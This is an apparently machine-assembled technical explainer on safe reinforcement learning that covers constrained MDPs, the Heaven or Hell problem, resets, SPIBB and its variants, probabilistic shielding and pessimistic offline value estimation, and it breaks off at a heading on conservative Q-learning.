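# Safe reinforcement learning with baseline policies, pessimism and shields

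## Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, data centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where some errors are unacceptable, for instance because a surgical robot cannot undo a cut. The field has three main families of methods: one starts from a policy that people already trust, one assumes the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain, and one blocks unsafe actions when the agent chooses them. All three rely on information that the agent has before it starts to learn. No algorithm can do without such information, as a short argument about two unlabelled actions shows.

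### A robot and a staircase

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a front desk, ten trips a day. On each trip it can take a corridor, which is slow and earns 6 points, or cut across the landing of a staircase, which is fast and earns 10. Each time it crosses the landing, it has a 2% chance of falling. If it falls, it earns nothing for that trip and can't make any more trips that day.

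This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state records whether the robot is upright and how many trips remain. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward from a given state. The policy "always take the corridor" has a value of 60 at the start of the day. "Always cross the landing" has a value of 10 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰), or about 90. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore cross the landing every time, even though it falls on roughly 18% of days.

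These calculations depend on the 2% figure, which the agent does not know. It can only estimate the risk by exploring, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. At 2% per crossing, it needs an average of 50 crossings to observe one fall, and it has to fall itself to observe it.

It is hard to say how far the reward for falling must be lowered before the agent behaves. The usual alternative is the constrained MDP, which the field credits to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It keeps harm in a separate cost signal and limits the expected total. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as finding the policy π that maximises the expected total reward J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is the safety budget. Both totals usually discount later steps by a factor γ below 1. Suppose a fall costs 1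 and the budget is 0.05 per day. Two crossings bring the expected cost to 1 − 0.98², about 0.04, and a third would bring it to 0.06, so a robot that does not randomise may cross twice. It should cross on the last two trips, when a fall loses the least reward, which gives a value of about 67.

### Four meanings of "safe"

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety, ranging from a dictionary definition to an agent's ability to undo its errors. Algorithms that come with guarantees mostly use four meanings of safety, which are easy to confuse.

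The weakest guarantee is that a new policy performs no worse than a baseline policy, which is given in advance and whose performance or safety people already accept. If the baseline is the corridor, worth 60, then crossing the landing ten times a day counts as safe in this sense, because it is worth 90. The guarantee concerns total reward, so it protects against harm only as far as the reward reflects harm.

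The remaining three limit harm directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them expected, probabilistic and state-wise safety. Expected safety is the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d above, which limits expected cost. It is convenient because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, but it limits only the average. A limit of 1 per day allows a policy that incurs no cost on 99 days and a cost of 100 on the hundredth.

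A limit on the probability of harm is closer to what most people have in mind. It keeps the chance of ever entering an unsafe state during the episode below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) notes that such constraints are hard to handle directly, so researchers often use a stricter one that limits the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. This works because the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most that expected number. The gap between the two can be wide. For the robot that always crosses the landing, the probability is 0.18, but the expected number of trips it ends at the bottom of the stairs is about 1.04, since a fall on the first trip counts ten times. Limiting the expected number therefore also rules out some policies whose probability of harm was acceptable.

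In the strictest sense, safety means that the agent never enters an unsafe state. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only above a stable surface. This rule applies at every step, regardless of any average over past or future steps. For the parcel robot, only the corridor meets this standard. Enforcing such a rule takes more than checking each state as the agent reaches it. A robot tipping over the top step is not yet in an unsafe state, but no action can prevent the fall. States from which the agent can no longer reliably prevent harm are called dangerous states, and a method has to recognise them before the agent enters them.

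### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Each of these meanings can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy the agent uses during learning. A safe final policy may be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, but not for one that learns on a real road. Wendl and colleagues write the stronger requirement as J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, …, N. They allow reward to fall short during learning and add up the shortfall as regret, which is the reward lost compared with a reference policy, here the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

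Guarantees of safety during training are much rarer than the name "safe reinforcement learning" suggests. Wachi and colleagues tabulate 18 algorithms that learn online, by acting in the environment, under an expected-cost limit. Only one has a theoretical guarantee that covers training. Five have one that holds after convergence, and the other twelve, including several of the most widely used, have neither. Among methods for a fixed limit at every step, however, seven of eight have a guarantee during training. The assumptions that Zhao and colleagues list for these step-by-step methods include a fully known model of the system, linear cost functions, and a default policy that is already safe.

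Safe exploration also affects what the agent can learn. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022), the agent first explores under a cost limit without seeing any reward, then receives a reward and a possibly different limit. Data gathered under the first limit may contain little information about the best actions under the second. The paper's algorithms overcome this with as many samples as unconstrained exploration needs, up to constant factors, but only because the agent starts with a safe baseline policy.

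### The Heaven or Hell problem

A three-state example shows that safe learning requires such a starting point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the example to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, and Osband and Van Roy (2016) call it "heaven and hell" in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*. The agent begins in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, which pays a reward of 1 on every step, and the other leads to Hell, which pays 0. The agent can't leave either one, and it has no information about which action leads where.

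Call the actions α and β, and let the agent have T steps. In World 1, α leads to Heaven; in World 2, β does. A learner is any rule, random or not, that picks actions on the basis of what it has observed so far. Before its first choice it has observed exactly the same things in both worlds, so it must choose α with the same probability p in both. The best policy earns T in either world. In World 1 the learner earns T with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T. In World 2 its expected regret is pT. The two add up to T whatever p is, and so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly T/2 in both, and every other learner does worse than that in one of the two worlds. (If rewards begin only on the step after the choice, T − 1 takes the place of T.)

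Regret of T/2 means that the agent loses half a point per step on average. Theorists call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. No algorithm achieves this here, because the only informative observation arrives after the choice. This holds even if the agent has unlimited memory and computing power and knows the full layout of both worlds, but not which one it is in. A partial hint reduces the regret, but the regret still grows in proportion to T. For example, if the odds are nine to one that α is right, choosing α has an expected regret of T/10.

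Caution does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent has a third action, waiting, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step and keeps both other options open. An agent that always waits never enters Hell, but it also never enters Heaven, and it again loses T/2 in both worlds compared with the best policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains that an untried action may be so good that the agent should not neglect it, or so bad that the agent should not risk it. The waiting agent does, however, have no regret relative to a baseline that always waits. This is one reason guarantees in this field so often compare the agent with a baseline or a mentor (a person or system that shows, on request, what it would do) rather than with the best possible policy.

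The case for prior knowledge is stronger still when the agent may not violate a constraint even once, because without such knowledge any first action could be a violation. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes this point for a simple control problem with unknown dynamics. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, make it for repeated decisions under an unknown safety rule, and conclude that the learner needs an initial set of actions guaranteed to be safe. They also show that even with such a set, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret down to zero if the safe actions reveal too little about the actions outside the set.

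### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error, either because an outside party may reset it from time to time or because the environment always offers a way back. A less obvious version changes the definition of success, so that the agent only has to do as well as possible from its current situation. By that standard, an agent permanently stuck with the lowest possible reward performs perfectly, because no action would earn it more. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents whose performance is certain to approach the best still attainable in every environment that a computer could simulate. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper shows that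 if the true environment offers no course of action with near-maximal reward forever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. Under that condition, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point where it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

A second group of methods gives the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy that satisfies it. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this means labelling the doors, or at least one action that does not lead to Hell. The third and smallest group provides outside help while the agent learns, usually from a mentor. The agent could solve Heaven or Hell by asking a single question. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a 2024 paper, left open whether an agent with one attempt and irreversible actions could keep both its regret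 and the number of questions it asks growing more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues later proved that it can, given a way to transfer advice between similar states.

The groups overlap in practice. Wendl et al. and Huang et al. both start from a safe policy and also let the agent reset after each episode.

### Resets and reversibility are assumptions too

Resets are easy to overlook because they are part of the standard formalism. *Deep SPI* (2025), a paper on improving policies with learned models, defines an episodic process as an MDP with a special reset state from which every action leads back to the start with probability 1. This makes the reset a property of the environment, and a very powerful one. If the Heaven or Hell problem restarts every H steps, the agent can try α once, and its total regret never exceeds H however long it runs.

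A simulator provides this property automatically, but elsewhere somebody has to supply it. For example, a robot that practises closing a door needs someone to open it again after each attempt. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* and estimate that typical benchmarks reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a few seconds or minutes of operation. A human who steps in every few hours or days would provide one reset per 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. In the paper's simulated tasks with interventions this scarce, both standard algorithms and algorithms designed for learning without resets struggled, and the agents often got stuck.

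Some systems can be reset only part of the time. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) gives the example of batch chemical reactors, which an operator can often restart early on but not after an irreversible reaction. The paper therefore explicitly assumes that the learner begins with at least one control setting that is safe with high probability and at least one that ends where a reset is possible. Even then, a reset restores only the system itself, so returning a test car to the starting line would not undo an injury to a pedestrian.

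Instead of relying on an outside party, one can assume that the dynamics are reversible, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Osband and Van Roy call such an MDP "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for the stronger case in which every policy eventually reaches every state, but other authors use "ergodic" for both. The diameter quantifies reversibility as roughly the number of steps needed to travel between the two states furthest apart. For an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, any algorithm's worst-case regret over T steps is at least of the order of √(SADT). This bound grows as errors become harder to reverse, and a trap makes the diameter infinite.

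Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that authors treat the assumption of reversibility as a harmless technicality when most physical systems are not reversible. A helicopter, for example, cannot undo a crash. They instead make reversibility a requirement, allowing only exploration policies from which the agent could, with a chosen probability, return to its starting point whenever someone recalls it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They also describe a case, similar to Heaven or Hell, in which the agent is certain that a way back exists but cannot tell which of two routes it is. Setting out is still unsafe, because one return policy has to work in all the worlds the agent considers possible.

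### What the three families take in

Methods with a baseline policy use a complete way of behaving that someone already accepts, often together with data recorded while it was running. The baseline may come from an engineer's rules, a human expert or training in a simulator. The methods depart from it only where they have reason to. Some use the recorded data to edit the baseline, and others choose a new policy between episodes. Others let the learner act freely but keep the baseline as a backup policy, which takes over in the middle of an episode when the learner's next action looks too risky. All of these methods need the baseline to be safe, but they don't require anyone to explain why it is.

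Pessimistic methods start from data, or from a set of models that the data have not ruled out, and score each uncertain option near the worst value that remains possible. Wendl and colleagues, for example, define the cost of a policy as its cost under the worst model in the set. An action missing from the data is then assigned a high cost, and the agent avoids it without ever having tried it. This works only if the set contains the true environment and the dataset has enough coverage, meaning that it represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Without enough coverage, the method scores good options as badly as poor ones and cannot tell them apart.

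A shield is built from a safety specification, which defines what must never happen, and a model of how the environment moves between states. The model can be an abstraction that keeps only what matters for safety. A program uses both to work out which actions could lead to harm, and at runtime the shield blocks or replaces any of those actions that the learner chooses. A shield does not need a trusted policy or a reward function, but someone must specify the danger in advance and model the relevant transitions correctly. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle for methods that confine the agent to a safe subset of behaviour, because that much knowledge of the environment is often unavailable.

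## Improving a baseline policy from recorded data

Many organisations already have a policy in operation and a record of what it did, such as a hospital's treatment files or a power company's years of data from a gas turbine controller. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning learns from such a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. Training therefore can't harm anyone, but the new policy still can once it is in use. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that a bad update may stay in effect for a long time. A company cannot quickly patch an agent that runs on many separate devices, and in crop management or clinical tests the outcome of a decision may take years to appear.

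Safe policy improvement is the task of producing, from the dataset alone, a policy that very probably performs no worse than the baseline policy that collected the data. Let ρ(π, M) be the value of policy π from the starting state of an MDP M, and let M* be the true environment. The new policy π must satisfy

Pr( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_b is the baseline, ζ is the loss that the user tolerates, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

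### Why the obvious method fails

The obvious method is to estimate each transition probability by its frequency in the dataset and then compute the best policy for the estimated model, M̂. If the baseline took an action 40 times in some state and reached the goal 10 times, the estimate is 1/4. This works well for actions with many samples and badly for rare ones. If the baseline took an action only once and happened to reach the goal, the estimate is 1, so the computed policy always takes that action. Such errors do not average out, because the optimiser maximises estimated value and so tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

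The method is safe if every state-action pair occurs often enough in the data. But Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that even on very small tasks, the rarest pair is almost always missing from the data. One could instead search for the policy that improves most on the baseline in the worst model consistent with the data, but that problem is NP-hard.

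### SPIBB step by step

Laroche and colleagues avoid both problems with an algorithm called SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It changes the baseline only where the data are plentiful:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold N∧ as uncertain.
3. For each uncertain pair, copy the baseline's probability.
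4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

Here is one state with three actions and a threshold of 20:

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 9 | 0.3 |
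| C | 0.2 | 80 | 6 | 0.7 |

Action B has the highest estimated value, but that estimate is based on five samples, so B keeps its baseline probability of 0.3. The baseline policy splits the other 0.7 between A and C, and the new policy gives all of it to C, which has the higher estimate of the two. If a later round of evaluation ranks A above C, the 0.7 moves to A.

B keeps its probability of 0.3 whatever its estimated value, even if all five recorded attempts went badly. A variant called Π≤b-SPIBB instead treats the baseline's probability as an upper limit. If B's estimated value were 1, this variant would reduce B's probability to 0 and always take C. The variant has no guarantee of improvement, but it was better and safer than the original in most of the paper's experiments.

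In the proof that copying the baseline is safe, each well-sampled action and any uncertain baseline actions that follow it count as a single action. The dataset contains enough outcomes of these combined actions because the baseline itself carried them out. SPIBB can therefore only exploit variation in the baseline's own behaviour. If the baseline always takes the same action in a state, every alternative has a count of zero, and the new policy copies the baseline there.

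### How strong is the guarantee?

With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy satisfies the criterion with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max bounds the size of the total reward, and γ is the discount factor. The first term covers estimation error. The second subtracts the new policy's improvement in the estimated model.

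Quadrupling the threshold halves the first term, but it also leaves fewer pairs that the algorithm may change. The error term grows roughly with the square root of the number of states, |S|, because the logarithm of 2^|S| is proportional to |S|. Increasing the confidence level has a smaller effect. With 25 states and four actions, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the threshold needed for the same error term by less than a fifth.

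The error term is small only when the dataset is very large. In a grid of 25 states with four actions, a total reward between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, a threshold of 20 gives an error term of about 126, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 32 million samples of every state-action pair that the algorithm is to change.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bound without changing the algorithm. The factor 2^|S| allows for actions that may lead to any state. The proof replaces each such action with a chain of steps with two outcomes each. The agent either reaches the first possible state or moves to the next step, where it either reaches the second state or moves on, and so on. The required number of samples then grows with the logarithm of |S| rather than with |S|. Even so, an MDP with 100 states and otherwise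 the same settings needs over 10 million samples per state-action pair. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) tested the bounds of several provably safe algorithms and also found that these bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

In practice, researchers therefore set the threshold by hand to values such as 3, 20 or 200. The theory explains the algorithm's form, but the evidence that it is safe at these thresholds comes from experiments.

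### Gridworld, random MDPs and a helicopter

Laroche and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated a new dataset and trained a new policy 100,000 times, then measured the average performance across all runs and across the worst 1%, which is more relevant to safety.

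The obvious method improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies. This sometimes happened even with very large datasets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. SPIBB performed at least as well as the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses when it used a low threshold with datasets of only ten episodes.

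The second test used randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and four actions, and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal behaviour, the obvious method had the best average performance and safety, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB is therefore most useful when the existing policy is already good, which is also when a bad update would do the most harm.

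The third test was a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Exact counts are useless here because the same state almost never occurs twice. SPIBB-DQN, which builds on a standard algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network, uses "pseudo-counts" instead. Each recorded transition with the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the count, with closer states adding more. Over 300 runs, the standard algorithm without SPIBB did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at every threshold of 1 or more, and its worst 10% of runs also beat the baseline's at thresholds of 8 or more. The guarantee does not apply here, since nobody has shown that pseudo-counts measure the network's true uncertainty.

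### Softer limits and unknown baselines

A fixed threshold is crude. At a threshold of 20, SPIBB may not touch a pair with 19 samples but may do anything it likes with a pair that has 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for change. In every state s, soft SPIBB requires

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

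where the error e(s, a) is proportional to one over the square root of the pair's count. In the example above, ignoring constants, the errors are 0.10 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.11 for C. With a budget of 0.1, the algorithm can move about 0.47 of probability from A to C, but only about 0.18 from B to C or from A to B. It can therefore act on weak evidence about B, to a limited extent.

The original safety proof for this method has a gap. It assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next, so that the expected error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the current error. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which an action leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final state receives about 1/n of the visits, so its error is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, two final states are enough to break the assumption. They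 also developed a corrected version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, that is provably safe. On their two benchmarks, however, the best SPIBB algorithm was another of their adaptations, which has no safety proof.

All of these algorithms need to know the baseline's probabilities, and often nobody has written them down. A hospital knows what its doctors did but has no formula for how they decided. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from the same dataset, by dividing the count of each action in a state by the number of visits to that state. This adds a further term to the tolerated loss:

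(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

where R_max is the largest reward per step, N is the number of recorded episodes, and the probability of failure rises by 2δ′. Steps within an episode depend on one another, so a few very long episodes do not help much. No setting of the algorithm can remove this term. If one could, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and receive a guarantee of near-optimal performance. For the 25-state grid with 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.05, the term is about 16, which is again far more than the reward at stake.

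The experimental results are much better than this bound. The same paper trained policies for the helicopter on 1,000 datasets of each size, with these results:

| Method | Runs better than baseline (3,000 transitions) | Mean reward | Runs better than baseline (10,000 transitions) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline itself | – | 2.27 | – | 2.27 |
| Double-DQN, no safeguard | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |
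| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| Soft SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |

The estimated baseline in the table is a neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions. On its own, it does clearly worse than the true baseline, with a mean reward of 1.47 on the small datasets and 1.88 on the large ones. With 10,000 transitions, both algorithms still match or beat the true baseline in nearly all runs. SPIBB is hard to call safe with 3,000 transitions, because it does worse than the true baseline in about two runs out of five.

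### Getting more out of the same data

More recent work tries to reduce the data SPIBB needs by using knowledge about the environment. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses the fact that the same unknown probability often applies to many transitions. On a frozen lake, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If a user can specify which transitions share a probability, the algorithm can pool their samples, so a state-action pair with only five samples of its own may still pass SPIBB's threshold. A second technique removes actions whose best possible result is worse than what the agent could guarantee by choosing another. This requires no data, only knowledge of the rewards and of which transitions are possible.

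Each technique reached the same performance with roughly a hundredth of the data in some test environments and had no effect in others. Pooling also adds risk, because one wrong estimate now affects every pair that shares it. In three environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than they did with ordinary SPIBB. According to the paper, these losses stayed within the tolerated loss ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in one environment, a simulated taxi. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in a rock-paper-scissors game reduced the problem, lowering ζ from about 41 to 19.

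Other researchers have extended the approach to new settings. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) covers environments that the agent can only partly observe. *Deep SPI* moves from recorded data to online learning with neural networks. It keeps each update close to the current policy, which serves as its reference point in place of a fixed baseline that people have already accepted. On a 57-game Atari benchmark, it matched or exceeded PPO, a widely used algorithm.

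### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires that the baseline collected the data. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB without this condition by filling the gridworld dataset with random behaviour while keeping the same baseline. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 episodes or fewer.

The environment must also stay the same. The guarantee compares two policies in the environment that produced the data, and SPIBB cannot detect that this environment has changed. Suppose the parcel robot's dataset was collected in summer and the landing is wet in winter. More summer data would only give a more precise estimate of a risk that is out of date. The baseline may also do worse in winter, but the new policy is at greater risk because every change to the baseline is based on the summer data.

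A shortage of data is less dangerous because, with too few samples, SPIBB returns a policy close to the baseline, which offers little or no improvement but is no worse.

The reward function is a bigger problem, because SPIBB can satisfy its guarantee while harm increases. Suppose the parcel robot's baseline crosses the landing on a random fifth of its trips and otherwise takes the corridor. It earns about 66 points a day and falls on about 4% of days. Given a long enough record, SPIBB produces a policy that crosses every time, because crossing earns more. The new policy counts as a safe improvement because it raises earnings to about 90 points a day, but the robot now falls on about 18% of days.

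If the baseline is unsafe, the new policy can be unsafe too, even when the reward measures harm correctly. A policy that crashes on 10% of days counts as no worse than a baseline that crashes on 11%. SPIBB may also preserve a dangerous action because it is rare in the data. If all five recorded uses of action B had ended in a crash, SPIBB would still choose B 30% of the time, as the baseline does.

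Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen make this criticism in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and propose a remedy. Their method uses the dataset to compute a range for each transition probability, then calculates how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state under the worst-case probabilities in those ranges. A shield removes the actions that exceed a risk limit, from both the baseline and the new policy. SPIBB then improves on this corrected baseline.

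The experiments show how much the original assumption matters because they used deliberately poor baselines, which in three of the four benchmarks were an even mixture of a sensible rule and random actions. With small datasets on a frozen lake, both the shielded and unshielded methods learned policies that failed to reach the goal, but the shielded policies almost always stayed out of the holes while the unshielded ones still took unsafe actions. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The shield was less successful in random MDPs, where many actions carry some risk of ending in a trap and small datasets still led to policies with a slightly negative value. The shield also requires someone to list the unsafe states and specify which transitions are possible, which SPIBB does not.

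## Pessimistic value estimates

Like SPIBB, a pessimistic learner is trained on a fixed dataset and has to avoid choosing actions that look better in the data than they are. SPIBB copies the baseline policy's probability for a poorly sampled action, while a pessimistic learner gives the action a low score. The pessimistic learner doesn't need the baseline's probabilities, and it can drop a rare action altogether.

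### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Suppose a dataset covers ten actions in a single state. Nine of them have a true value of 0.5 and appear 100 times each. The tenth has a true value of 0 and appears once. Each recorded reward is the action's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates for the nine good actions are typically off by about 0.1, but the estimate for the tenth is a single noisy reward. In about 26% of such datasets, that estimate is the highest, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate takes the worst one.

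Picking the highest of the ten estimates introduces bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the estimation errors both depend on the same dataset. An online agent can correct the mistake by trying the action and seeing the result, but an offline learner cannot.

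The remedy is to subtract from each value estimate a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer samples. A natural choice is 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. An action estimated at 0.8 from 4 samples scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An action estimated at 0.6 from 400 samples scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the learner picks it. In the example with ten actions, this penalty lowers the chance of picking the worst action from 26% to about 6%, and a penalty of 2/√n lowers it to under 1%.

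To get a guarantee, the penalty has to be large enough to hold for every action at once. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, describe a rule of this kind for one-step decisions. In each state s, the learner picks the action a with the highest value of

r̂(s, a) − β · √( log(|S||A| / δ) / n(s, a) ),

where r̂ is the average recorded reward, β is a constant and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slowly with the number of states and actions. An optimistic learner would add this term instead of subtracting it, so that it tries uncertain actions and learns from them.

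### Pessimistic value iteration

Most tasks have more than one step, and an overestimate at a late step then inflates the value of every earlier action that leads there. Jin and colleagues therefore apply the penalty at every step. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the end:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
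2. For each state and action at step h, add the estimated reward to the estimated average value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a).
4. If the result is below 0 or above the largest total reward still possible, move it to the nearer limit.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest score. That score becomes the state's value when the algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 for the step before.

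An action with thousands of samples can still get a low score if it leads to a part of the environment that the data barely cover, because its score includes the penalties from later steps.

The penalty must be an "uncertainty quantifier", meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result of step 2 differs from its true counterpart by at most Γ_h(s, a) for all states, actions and time steps simultaneously. The data must also come from the environment in which the policy will run. The guarantee doesn't require a particular policy to have collected the data, and the person or program collecting them may have changed behaviour along the way.

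### Where the remaining loss comes from

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and V̂(π) its pessimistic score. Let π* be the optimal policy and π̂ the policy with the highest score. Adding and subtracting the two scores splits the loss into three terms:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle term cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest score. The last term is the amount by which the score overestimates the chosen policy's value. Without a penalty, the spurious correlation can make this term large. Pessimistic scores never exceed the true values, so they prevent the last term from being positive. The loss is therefore at most V(π*) − V̂(π*), the amount by which the score underestimates the optimal policy's value.

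At any step, the estimate may be too low by Γ, and the algorithm then subtracts another Γ. The score therefore falls short by at most 2Γ per step. Adding this up over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits gives the bound of Jin and colleagues:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σ_{h=1…H} E_{π*}[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ].

Here E_{π*} is the average over episodes in which the agent follows the optimal policy. In a one-step task where 1/√n is a valid penalty for an action with n samples, the learner loses at most 0.1 if the best action has 400 samples, even if every other action has only one. If the best action has 4 samples, the bound is 1, and more data on the other actions would not reduce it.

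The paper also proves that this result is close to the best possible for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a list of known features. In the worst case, any algorithm's expected return falls short of the optimal policy's by at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the number of features and the episode length.

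### Why covering one good policy is enough

Suppose a policy's true value is 10, and the data cover it well enough that its pessimistic score is 9. The learner chooses the policy with the highest score, so its choice must score at least 9. Scores never exceed true values, so the chosen policy's true value is also at least 9. This holds even if the data cover the other policies poorly.

Without pessimism, the learner can choose a bad policy because it overestimated that one policy's value, so guarantees require the data to cover every policy that the learner might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 overview, describes the improvement from pessimism as a move from all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage. The learner can then compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if that policy is not optimal.

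Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure coverage with a coefficient C*. It is the smallest number such that, for every state-action pair,

(share of time the optimal policy spends on the pair) ≤ C* × (the pair's share of the data).

If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 2% of the data, C* is at least 5. A value of 1 means the data came from the optimal policy. In the paper's bound for a pessimistic algorithm, the main error term is proportional to √(C*/N) for N recorded transitions, so if C* is five times as large, keeping this term the same size takes five times as much data. If the data lack a pair that the optimal policy uses, C* is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without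 further assumptions.

Because the definition refers to state-action pairs rather than whole episodes, a pessimistic learner can combine a recorded policy that handles the first half of a task well with another that handles the second half well. Simple imitation of the data can't do this, and its error bound in the same paper contains a term, (C* − 1)H/2, that remains however much data is collected. When C* is exactly 1, however, pessimism has no advantage over imitation unless the environment has some helpful structure.

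### Conservative Q-learning

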